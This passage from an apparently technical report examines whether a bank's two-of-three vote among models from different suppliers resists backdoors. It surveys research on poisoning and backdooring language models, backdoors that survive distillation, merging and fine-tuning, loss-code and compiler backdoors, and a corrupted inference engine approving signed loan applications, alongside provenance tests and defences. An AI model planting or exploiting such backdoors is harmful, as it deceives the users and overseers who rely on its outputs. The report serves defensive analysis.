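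### Does the same poison give the same backdoor?

A poisoned source defeats the vote only if several models learn the same trigger from it.

In experiments so far, different models trained on the same poisoned data have often acquired the same backdoor. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on the same poisoned instruction data. Each planted trigger made the models misclassify text between 88% and 99% of the time, compared with about 20% for a phrase that was not in the poisoned data. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports a similar result for images, where one poisoning method worked at least 99.6% of the time in three different network designs when there was no defence.

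Backdoors can also transfer unevenly between models. *BAPLe++* (2026) studied medical image models that users adapt with a prompt, a small learned input that hospitals can share. A backdoored prompt from MedCLIP stayed almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, but prompts moved from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP lost much of their effect.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness in hidden preferences. They fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers that did not openly refer to a target, then asked the models to name a favourite.

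| Model | Named Ronald Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B (Google) | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B (Alibaba) | 96% | 12% |
| Any of the three after clean training | 0% | 0% |

If the models' answers were otherwise independent, a two-out-of-three vote would name Reagan 73% of the time and Catholicism 21% of the time, compared with 59% and 30% for a model picked at random. So, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, voting makes a poison that works well in two models more effective, and one that works moderately in all three less effective.

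Training data made up only of such answers is an extreme case. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned ones. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had as much effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. That contradicts the constant-number rule, so the rule probably holds for some kinds of poison, such as a fixed phrase tied to a fixed response, and not for others. A supplier who mixes data from many places gets some protection against poison whose effect depends on its percentage.

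### When suppliers train on one another's outputs

Suppliers also share data by training on the output of each other's models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller student model on answers from a stronger teacher model. This could carry a backdoor from one supplier to another without any contact between them.

Ordinary backdoors mostly don't pass from a teacher model to a student through distillation. De Muri and colleagues distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2 on clean prompts. The backdoors worked 10% to 93% of the time in the teachers but at most 6% of the time in the students, little above the rate without a trigger. A rare trigger almost never appears in the distillation data, so the student gets almost no examples of the backdoored behavior. A backdoor the researchers designed specifically to survive distillation worked in up to about 60% of attempts on the student.

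This method of distillation needs the teacher's full probabilities for each token. A developer can get these from a model with open weights but often not from a rented service, so the risk is greatest where several suppliers distil from the same popular open model.

Preferences without a trigger pass between models more easily. In work on subliminal learning, a model picked up a liking for owls from strings of random numbers that another model generated. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a preference passed from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They report that earlier transfers between different base models, such as from GPT-4o to Qwen, had failed, which suggested that suppliers with unrelated models were safe. They also created preferences that appeared only after a trigger phrase. None of the 11 data-cleaning methods reliably stopped the effect, including having another model paraphrase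 every answer.

### Learning only what several sources agree on

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) applies agreement during training. The method suits a developer who buys fine-tuning data for one task from several sources and doesn't know which are honest.

1. She fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each source's data. These copies are the teachers.
2. The teachers jointly write new answers to all the prompts, one token at a time, under a rule that keeps only what they agree on.
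3. She fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers. Only this student goes into service.

The simplest rule gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, and then scales the results so that they add up to 1:

score(v) = minᵢ πᵢ(v)

Suppose a poisoned teacher starts an answer with "Eagle" 95% of the time and "The" 4% of the time, while a clean teacher uses these openings 0.1% and 50% of the time. Taking the lower probability for each word gives scores of 0.001 for "Eagle" and 0.04 for "The". If no other word scores noticeably, scaling the scores to sum to 1 gives "Eagle" a probability of about 2.4%. Scaling raises it above the clean teacher's 0.1% because the two teachers' distributions overlap so little.

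A second rule avoids this by comparing each teacher with the base model. If all the teachers raise a token's probability, the rule applies the smallest increase, and likewise for decreases. Otherwise it uses the base model's probability. One clean teacher is enough to block a change that the others share, but the rule relies on the base model being sound.

In the first test, two sources taught a student model to end its answers with a joke, which stood for the skill the developer wants. Each source also taught its own unwanted opening word. The student ended 94% of 320 answers with a joke and never used either opening word. In a second test, the unwanted behaviour was a hidden preference for pandas or eagles, passed on through number sequences. The student kept 86% of the joke endings, and its preference for the two animals rose by about half a percentage point in total.

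In a third, more practical test, four teacher models learned to classify what users were asking for, and up to three of them also trained on bad medical advice. The student models classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model, and gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5% of answers.

For comparison, Narang and colleagues tried the consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues, which accepts or rejects whole answers. It abstained on every request in the first test. The new method works token by token, so it can drop a disputed opening word and keep the rest of the answer, but it lacks a guarantee like the one consensus sampling gives.

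Requiring all the teachers to agree also lets one source block the skill being taught. When one of four sources left out the joke, the joint answers never contained it in 128 tries. When the rule required only three teachers to agree, the joke appeared in 104. But the looser rule let more harm through. With one, two and three badly trained teachers, 1, 13 and 36 out of 80 medical answers were bad.

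The method works only if the wanted behaviour comes from more sources than any unwanted one. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that one attacker posing as several sources can break this condition, and that they haven't tested sources who know the rule and adapt to it. They also made the test data themselves, so the experiments don't show that separately collected datasets differ enough.

The condition may fail when the poison comes from a public source. If three data companies all started from the same poisoned instruction set, the teachers agree on the poisoned behavior and the student learns it. The method is more useful against a single dishonest data company. It can help even if that company corrupts every example it sells, which the vote-count guarantees for partitioned data don't cover.

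### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a cryptographic secret

If an attacker could plant a cryptographic backdoor through public data, the bank would face the worst case, an undetectable backdoor in all three models. Kaneko's result rules out much of this danger.

The proof starts from the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, which Kaneko calls the verifier, V. A poisoning attacker cannot write V into the weights. He can only supply examples, each labelled according to whether V says that the backdoor should fire, and let the training procedure do the rest. If the attack succeeds, the trained model fires on nearly all triggers and hardly any other inputs. So the training procedure has taken a set of labelled examples S and turned them into a working test for V:

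h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S fires on x, and 0 otherwise

Installing the backdoor is a way of learning V, so anyone else with as many labelled examples, including a defender, can learn V by the same procedure. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy of V will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

The defender can therefore learn any V that ordinary training can learn from examples. If V is too hard to learn, as a function scrambled by a cryptographic key would be, the attacker's own training run fails to learn it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. A defender who sees the input can read a key placed there, and a key in the weights got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

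Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position, and the other on a secret weighted sum of all 16. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, attackers installed the single-position rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. For the weighted sum, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The models memorised many training examples but learned no rule that worked on new ones.

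Three published attacks use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers to evade detectors. All three had the same result, with attacker and defender within two percentage points of each other.

The theorem concerns reconstruction, not detection. It assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, and does not cover how she gets them or whether she can tell that a model has a backdoor. This is a serious gap for the bank. If all three models contain the same backdoor, they will not disagree on the triggered applications, so the bank might notice only when the loans go unpaid.

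Kaneko's experiments suggest how hard it is to get examples from the model alone. They used an existing tool to search the model for trigger phrases, then labelled each suggestion by checking whether it activated the backdoor. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or two phrases. When three to eight phrases all had to appear together, the defender needed more examples. With ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

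The defender must also have the weights and know how the attacker trained the model, so a customer of a rented service can't apply the method herself. The theorem covers only information that enters through labels or data computed from labelled examples. It does not cover several other channels: the random numbers used in training, direct changes to the weights, training inputs optimised against a secret, and a link to an outside service. Free-form web text may not fit the definition, since its author doesn't have to work from labelled examples. Kaneko notes, however, that every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of the other channels, and that no known poisoning attack has used those channels to achieve cryptographic hardness.

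The proofs of undetectability cover the weights and the random numbers, which each supplier controls unless it builds on somebody else's model or tools. They do not cover public data, the channel that suppliers share most widely. This suits the bank fairly well. A backdoor that it has no hope of finding is more likely to be in only one supplier's model, so the vote can block it. A single poisoned public source could affect enough models to decide the vote, but the bank at least has a chance of finding the resulting backdoor.

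The search is also more useful in that case, because a trigger found in one model can be tried on all the others. The bank could search an open-weight model trained on the same public data as its suppliers' models, then test any triggers it finds on the models it can only rent access to. Triggers transfer unevenly between models, so the bank should search more than one open-weight model, and finding nothing would not rule out backdoors in the suppliers' models.

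## Shared base models and toolchains

Poisoned web pages have to get past each supplier's filters, and even then they make up a tiny part of the training data. A backdoor in a base model avoids both obstacles, because a supplier that starts from another's weights inherits everything in them. Suppliers that share no weights may still use the same software to train and run their models, and that software can also contain a backdoor.

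### Different names, the same weights

In March 2026, Cursor, a company that sells a programming assistant, released a coding model named Composer 2. Within hours, a developer who inspected the service's responses found an internal name beginning with "kimi-k2p5". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and its co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving this out of the announcement "was a miss", as Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports. Moonshot said it had authorised the use.

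Nothing suggests that either model has a backdoor. But if the bank had asked Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 and a third model to write the same program and voted on the results, two of the three votes would have come from the same original weights, even though three companies supplied the models. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. The further training may explain why the two models score differently on coding tests, but it is weak evidence that a backdoor in the base would be gone, because clean training data rarely includes the trigger.

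In August 2026, Harvey, which sells AI tools to more than 1,300 law firms and other organisations, released a legal model that it had also built on a Moonshot model, the newer Kimi K3, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026). Because K2.5 and K3 are different releases, someone who tampered only with the K2.5 file would not have affected Harvey, but a dishonest employee at Moonshot might have reached the customers of both companies.

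These links also change over time. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor is training new models from scratch on SpaceX hardware, so it may soon stop using Moonshot's weights. The bank therefore has to ask about a model's ancestry again with every new version.

A dispute over Rio 3.5, an open model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, shows how developers can disclose only part of a model's ancestry. The model's page credited Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as its base from early on but omitted Nex-N2-Pro, a model from another developer, Nex-AGI (AkitaOnRails, *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?*, 2026). The page (prefeitura-rio, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*) now describes the model as a merge of the two, followed by distillation from an unnamed "stronger model", and includes an apology for the upload of the wrong file. Nex-N2-Pro is itself built on Qwen3.5 (tarruda, *Rio 3.5 Open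 397B GGUF*), so a vote among Rio, Nex and Qwen would be a vote among models that share a base.

Two services could be even more closely linked if one passed requests to the other. Anthropic has accused two competitors, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of sending users' prompts to its Claude model, and China's internet regulator is investigating, according to *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026). The investigation does not establish that the accusation is true. If it is, a vote among the three services might sometimes count Claude's answer three times.

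### What survives retraining

Gu and colleagues showed early on that a backdoor can pass from a base model to a product. They retrained a backdoored street-sign network on Swedish signs, and the backdoor still worked. Developers usually adapt an image model by keeping its early layers, which detect general shapes, and retraining only the last few. If the early layers have learned to respond to the trigger, they still respond to it in the new model. Gu and colleagues also examined how people obtained pretrained models and found that an attacker could often have substituted a backdoored one.

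The sticker made the original network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, but it only made the Swedish network's errors more frequent. Two products built on the same base model might therefore give different wrong answers, except in yes-or-no decisions, where only one wrong answer is possible.

Later, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed that an attacker who expects a buyer to fine-tune a language model can prepare the weights so that the backdoor survives. In pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, a harmful command also survived clean post-training, although Souly and colleagues saw a simpler backdoor fade slowly. A signature backdoor in a base model would probably survive too and reach every product built on that model.

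### Two models with the same mistakes

Buyers can't rely on suppliers to disclose a shared base, so they may look for signs of one in the models' answers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the strangest pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X. Both were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those and different ones on about four questions. By the same measure, two Meta models known to be related agreed on 97%.

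A voter that compared these two models would have exposed almost none of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated direct relationship between them. One company may have licensed the other's model, both may have trained on very similar data, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers under both names. The figure doesn't prove common ancestry, but it justifies asking both companies whether the models are related and treating the pair as one vote until they answer.

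Similar answers can be misleading evidence that two models share a base model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a base model and a model derived from it. A test of whether one model was derived from another therefore needs evidence that similar training data alone could not produce.

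### Testing for a common ancestor

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found such evidence in the order of a network's hidden units. Developers start training from random weights, so every order of the units is equally likely. If two developers start separately, unit 7 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 7 in the other than any other unit there. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves each one in its place.

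The test takes the same layer from both models and works in three steps.

1. Measure how similar each unit in one model is to every unit in the other.
2. Find the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity.
3. Check how closely that matching follows the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on.

The result is a p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least this closely by chance. With ten units, a perfect match would occur by chance about once in 3.6 million (10!) trials, and real layers have thousands of units.

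Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 open models with the same architecture, 12 of them fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. Among the 210 pairs, the test identified all 69 that were not independent. It even worked for Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in its original training. Cursor's account of Composer 2 implies that it used about three times as much compute as Moonshot did, so the Llemma result does not show that the test would work there.

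A supplier can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that runs both models on the same inputs, matches units by how they respond, and then measures the similarity. It gave values close to zero for every dependent pair they tried, even after they had retrained whole layers from scratch. On 141 independent pairs, the values spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should, though no proof guarantees this. The second test can also compare models of different shapes and locate the parts they share. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

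Both tests need the weights of both models, so they can't be used on a model that is only available as a rented service. They also define independence narrowly. Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random, so two models with separate random starts count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, obtained through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if this is true, the tests would classify the companies' models as independent of Claude, as long as each company started from its own random weights.

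Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test of whether a model descends from a particular training run, for use when the model's weights are secret. Language models remember recent training examples better than older ones, so a descendant should assign slightly higher probability to the later examples of that run than to the earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so any other model should show no such trend. The tester obtains the suspect model's probabilities for many examples and checks whether they rise with the examples' position in the training order.

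The test was run on more than 40 models fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million. The test classed two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same data as independent, so it distinguishes shared ancestry from shared data. A variant needs only a few hundred tokens of text from the suspect model, but the tester has to repeat the last part of the training run, perhaps 1% of it, on reshuffled data.

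The bank would need the ordered training data to run the test itself. Some open projects publish this data, but commercial developers usually keep it private, so the bank would have to ask the developer of the suspected base model to run the test.

| Check | What the tester needs | What a positive result shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing wrong answers | Answers from both models | The models make the same mistakes | The reason for it |
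| Zhu and colleagues' tests | Weights of both models | Both come from the same starting weights | Shared data, distillation, shared tools |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' test | The base model's training data in order, and probabilities or text from the other model | The second model comes from that training run | Any other base model, shared data, shared tools |

If all three checks are negative, the models probably have separate starting weights, but the bank would still have to ask about the data and tools.

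### Averaging the weights

Models fine-tuned from the same base have their units in the same order, so developers can merge them by averaging their weights and get a model that works. Merging looks like a less compute-intensive substitute for a vote, since the bank would combine several suppliers' models and run only one.

Let B be the base model's weights and Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ the changes that three suppliers made to it. The average is

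B + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃) / 3

Merging shrinks a backdoor in one supplier's Δ to a third of its strength, but a backdoor in B stays at full strength however many models the bank merges. The same arithmetic applies to Rio. Nex-AGI reports that Rio's weights were about 0.6 times Nex-N2-Pro plus 0.4 times Qwen3.5. Since Nex-N2-Pro is Qwen3.5 plus some changes, Rio is all of Qwen3.5 plus about 60% of those changes.

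Merging models can work well against backdoors added by one supplier. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) planted five kinds of backdoor in copies of one small language model, BERT, while fine-tuning them to classify text as positive or negative. The table shows how often each trigger produced the attacker's answer.

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | Merged with the four other backdoored models and a clean one | Clean model alone |
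|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59% | 13% | 9% |
| An inserted sentence | 100% | 35% | 4% | 4% |
| A sentence structure | 96% | 39% | 19% | 17% |
| Replaced words | 98% | 66% | 32% | 22% |
| Words typical of one answer | 82% | 58% | 48% | 41% |

The merged models were as accurate on ordinary text as the originals. Merging the five backdoored models without the clean one still largely removed the backdoors, because each had a different trigger. Unrelated attackers at different suppliers would also be likely to use different triggers, and voting also works well in that case. If the five had contained the same backdoor, their average would have contained it too.

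Later attacks were designed to survive merging. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, found that existing backdoors in image models worked less than 20% of the time after merging, because merging scales down the attacker's changes. Their own attack worked more than 90% of the time, even though the attacker contributed only one of the merged models. They trained the backdoor so that its trigger works whether the merge gives the attacker's model a large or small weight. At a very small weight, the merged model is essentially the base model plus the other suppliers' changes, so the trigger has to work on those too.

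Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (*Backdoor Vectors*, 2025) trace the success of this attack to the shared base. Anyone who contributes a model can download the base, search it for patterns that already fool it, and train the backdoor around one of them. They also made the attack stronger by combining several backdoors and keeping only the weight changes that had the same direction in all of them. Even a backdoor triggered by a simple fixed pattern could then survive merging with nine clean models. As a defence, they propose planting a known backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, working out how it changes the weights, and subtracting those changes from the merged model. This weakens unknown backdoors that change the weights in a similar way. None of the three studies tested a cryptographic backdoor.

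Weaknesses in a shared base model can also undermine a vote. If three suppliers fine-tune the same open model, an attacker can search that model for a pattern that makes it fail, then try the pattern on all three products without corrupting any supplier. Fine-tuning may remove some of these weaknesses, so the bank would need to test how often such patterns still work on the products.

### Backdoors in the training code

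Suppliers with separate data and starting weights may still use the same training code. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the code that computes the loss, the measure of a model's error that training adjusts the weights to reduce.

The malicious code first computes the normal loss on each batch of examples. It then copies the batch, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's labels and computes a second loss on those. It returns a weighted sum:

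loss = α₀ × normal loss + α₁ × backdoor loss

The code can add another term that helps the model evade known detectors. It sets the weights α during training so that learning the backdoor doesn't interfere with learning the task. The attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model, and the supplier's dataset contains no poisoned examples for an auditor to find.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the method to make a single pixel trigger errors in image classifiers, and to make a model that counts the faces in a photograph secretly identify particular people. They also made a model rate every film review containing a certain name as positive, a backdoor that required no change to the input.

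In 2020, the automated tests in three of the most popular code collections for training models checked that the loss had the right shape, for instance one number per batch, but not that its value was right. Checking the value is hard because results on graphics processors vary slightly from run to run. The projects' main defence was people reading each change to the code. They may have improved their tests since, but the attack would still be simple to write.

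If three suppliers installed the same corrupted library, their models would all learn the same trigger and vote to approve the attacker's loan. The tests of ancestry would not detect this, because each model started from its own random weights.

Kaneko's result about poisoned labels probably applies to this attack, since the attack works by showing the model labelled examples. But whoever controls the training code can do more than add examples. A shared library could use the same secret for all its users when it draws the random numbers for Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box undetectable backdoor. Suppliers that had no contact with each other would then have the same undetectable backdoor, though only in networks whose first layer stays random.

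No test of the three models would reveal the doctored numbers, but someone who read the library's source code could find the routine that produced them.

### Trusting the compiler

Reading source code helps only if the running program was built faithfully from it. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) explained how a compiler can insert a backdoor into a program without leaving any trace in the source code.

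Thompson described a compiler that detects when it is compiling the program that checks passwords, and makes that program also accept a secret password chosen by the attacker. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second trick. The compiler also detects when it is compiling a new version of itself, and inserts both tricks into the result. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes the tricks from the source. Every new compiler built with the corrupted one still contains both tricks, even though its source is clean.

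*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (David Wheeler, 2005) describes a defense that uses a second compiler from another supplier. Suppose the bank has the source code of compiler A and a working copy of A that it doesn't trust.

1. Compile A's source with the second compiler. The result is a new copy of A whose machine code looks different, because another compiler produced it, but which should behave as the source prescribes.
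2. Use this new copy to compile A's source again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the untrusted copy of A.

If the untrusted copy is uncorrupted, it and the copy from the first step are the same program in different machine code, so they must give the same output for the same input. A perfect match therefore means that the untrusted copy corresponds to its source. The check fails only if the second compiler contains a matching trick. That compiler can be slow, or bad at most things, as long as it compiles this one program correctly. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The comparison exposed the corruption.

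Wheeler's method applies the N-version idea to inspection. It gives a much clearer result than comparing models because two honest builds should match bit for bit, while honest models from two suppliers always differ.

### What carries over to training

Wheeler's method applies directly to every ordinary program in the chain, including the compilers that build the training framework. One might try to extend it to the model by treating the data and training recipe as source code and the weights as the compiled program. A second party would then repeat the training with different tools and compare the weights.

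The difficulty is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In the 32-bit arithmetic common on GPUs, calculating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software version and the timing. Small differences early in training grow and produce different final weights.

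Two honest runs therefore rarely match bit for bit, and a check has to allow some distance between them, as Jia and colleagues' replicated training does. An attacker can try to hide a backdoor within that distance. The bank could force exact agreement by fixing the hardware and software versions, but then a corrupted tool would produce the same backdoor in both runs. Wheeler's method works because different compilers can still produce identical results.

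Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, obtained identical weights on three types of GPU by training with extra precision, rounding the results, and recording which way to round in doubtful cases. The models were small by current standards, and all the GPUs came from Nvidia. If the approach extends to other makers' chips and to frameworks that share little code, replicated training would come close to Wheeler's check.

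Even a perfect match between the two runs would show only that the stated data and recipe produce those weights. Poisoned data would produce the same backdoor in both runs, just as malicious source code produces a malicious program with any compiler.

### From finished weights to answers

After a model is trained, many buyers run it through a machine-learning compiler, which translates the network into fast code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a compiler can insert a backdoor that is absent from both the training data and the weights. Checks on the weights would miss this backdoor because it is added after them, during compilation.

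Attackers can also compromise suppliers through shared libraries. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to a public index under the name of a component used by PyTorch, a popular training framework. For about five days, people who installed the test builds of PyTorch on Linux received it, according to the PyTorch developers. The package copied data and did not tamper with models, but it ran on the computers that people used to build them.

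Model hosts distribute the finished files. Rio's developers say its wrong upload was an accident, but it shows that the file under a model's name can differ from the model its page describes. The bank should get a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, directly from the supplier and check the download against it. This guards against a dishonest host but not a dishonest supplier.

Cloud platforms have more power, because they see every request and can change any answer. Moonshot said its arrangement with Cursor ran through Fireworks AI, a company that serves models for others. If the bank rented two suppliers' models through one such platform, whoever controlled the platform could change both models' votes without altering either model.

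The bank could avoid that problem by running the weights on its own computers, but it would probably then use the same inference engine for all three models. An inference engine is the program that loads a model's weights and computes its answers. Rio's page gives instructions for two open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, each of which can run many developers' models. A corrupted engine could implement Goldwasser and colleagues' construction in a few lines of ordinary code, by checking every loan application for a valid signature and returning "approve" for all three models when it finds one.

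A second engine is a good check here. The bank can run the same weights on both engines and compare the answers, which should agree except for rounding. If rounding shifts a loan score by at most 0.00001 and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about one application in 50,000 is close enough to the threshold for rounding to make the engines disagree. The rate assumed earlier for models from different suppliers was 3%, so a disagreement between engines is much more worth investigating. The check requires a second run of each model, and it works only if the engines don't share the corrupted part. For example, vLLM and SGLang both use PyTorch, so comparing them could miss a backdoor there.

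### Three suppliers, layer by layer

The bank can put all of this into a table before it relies on a vote. Suppose it has weights from three suppliers, A, B and C, and runs the models itself. Supplier B says that it started from an open model, M. Supplier C says that it trained its own model, but the second test by Zhu and colleagues shows that B's and C's models have a common ancestor, and a comparison with M confirms it.

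| Layer | A | B | C | M, the base of B and C | What still coincides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Common Crawl | Own loan records | Licensed bank records | Common Crawl | **All three** |
| Base model | None | M | M, not disclosed | None | **B and C** |
| Framework | PyTorch | JAX | TensorFlow | PyTorch | **All three** |
| Compiler that built the framework | GCC | Clang | Clang | GCC | **All three** |
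| Training hardware | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Nvidia | **All three** |
| Host | Bank's servers, one engine | Same | Same | Not used | **All three** |
| Voter | One program at the bank | Same | Same | Not used | **All three** |

The bank has to fill in each row for every ancestor of a model. B and C answered only for their own fine-tuning, but their models also inherit whatever happened to M, which was trained on the same web archive as A's model, with the same framework, compiler and make of chip. Without the column for M, the suppliers' answers would look reassuring, with three sets of data, three frameworks and three makers of chips, and no match before the host except the compiler that B and C share.

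A match in the table shows only that an attacker had an opportunity. If somebody corrupted PyTorch after M was finished, the backdoor could be in A's model but not in B's or C's. The real table should therefore record versions and dates as well as names. A backdoor from M's data or tools would also have to survive fine-tuning at B and C.

The obvious first step is to replace C, for example with a supplier D that trained its own model from scratch on openly licensed text, using JAX, Clang and Google's chips. No layer of training would then be common to all three models, but A and M would still share data, framework, compiler and hardware. A corrupted version of any of these could give A's and B's models the same backdoor, which is enough to win a two-out-of-three vote.

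This problem is hard to avoid when a layer has few makers. If there are only two serious choices for some tool, at least two of any three suppliers must use the same one. The bank can look for a third choice, or it can require all three models to approve a loan, so that D's refusal stops an attack through the tools that A and B share. Unanimity doesn't stop an attack through the host or the voter, which the bank made common to all three.

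The bank has more control over the inference engines and the voter. It can run the models on separate machines, with engines that share as little code as possible. The voter only has to compare three answers, so it can be short enough for several people to read in full, and the bank can use Wheeler's method to check the compiler that builds it.

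## How much risk reduction can be claimed, and at what cost

Once the bank knows what its three models share, it has to tell its risk managers, and perhaps a regulator, how much safer the vote makes the bank. Engineers who build redundant safety equipment face the same question, and they seldom claim nearly as much risk reduction as independent failures would give.

### Counting common failures as a fixed share

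The simplest way to give credit for redundancy is the beta-factor model. It treats a fixed share β of each channel's failures as common to all the channels, and the rest as independent. (A channel is one of the redundant parts, such as a pressure sensor with its own wiring.) If each of two channels fails on a fraction p of demands, the occasions when the plant needs it, both fail with probability

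βp + (1 − β)²p²

Suppose either of two sensors can shut down a boiler, each fails on one demand in 1,000, and β, the share of failures with a common cause, is 5%. The probability that both fail from a common cause is 0.00005, and the probability that both fail independently is about 0.0000009. Adding the second sensor makes a failed shutdown about 20 times less likely, compared with 1,000 times if all failures were independent. More reliable sensors would barely increase this gain, because it can never exceed 1/β.

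IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a version of the model. Engineers score their design on a checklist of factors such as physical separation and differences between the channels, and the score gives a β between 0.5% and 10%. This method covers only hardware failures. For software, the standard calls for an analysis of common causes but gives no formula. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) quotes a passage from the standard that rules out any general algorithm for combining protective measures. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, treats dissimilar versions as extra protection on top of its other requirements, because it is usually impossible to measure how dissimilar they are.

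One could still estimate β from an experiment. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs failed about a seventeenth as often as single programs, which corresponds to a β of between 5% and 6%. But a shared fault can go a long time without showing up in accident records. Ashmore and colleagues cite an Airbus A330 whose three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei in 2020. The same software had been through more than 8.7 million flight cycles without a similar report.

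A β estimated from accidents is even less useful against an attacker. It is the share of accidental failures that coincide, but an attacker chooses which failures to cause. If he can use a route that reaches every model, all his successful attacks may go through it, and the share would then be 100%.

The model also makes the common risk proportional to the chance of compromising each channel. If tighter security at the bank's suppliers cuts that chance from 1% to 0.1%, a β of 5% means the common risk falls from 0.0005 to 0.00005. But a poisoned public dataset is as likely as before, and may be more likely, because attackers who can no longer bribe a supplier's engineer will look for another way in.

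### Pairing a tested channel with one that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a better template. It starts from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might contain no design faults.

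Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure. For the simple channel, B, they consider how likely it is to be imperfect, rather than how often it fails.

1. The system fails on a demand only if the complex channel, A, fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. Imperfection is a fact about B as a whole, so it carries no information about whether A will fail on a demand that arrives at random.

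If A fails on a random demand with probability p_A, and B is imperfect with probability p_B, then

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

A calculation for two ordinary channels would need the covariance term from Littlewood and Miller's model, because some demands are hard for both. The term is not needed here, because a perfect channel also handles the hard demands.

An assessor's beliefs about the two numbers can still depend on each other. If she sees A fail in testing, she may suspect that somebody misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate probability C, which plays the same part as the shared cause in the earlier formula for a vote:

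C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

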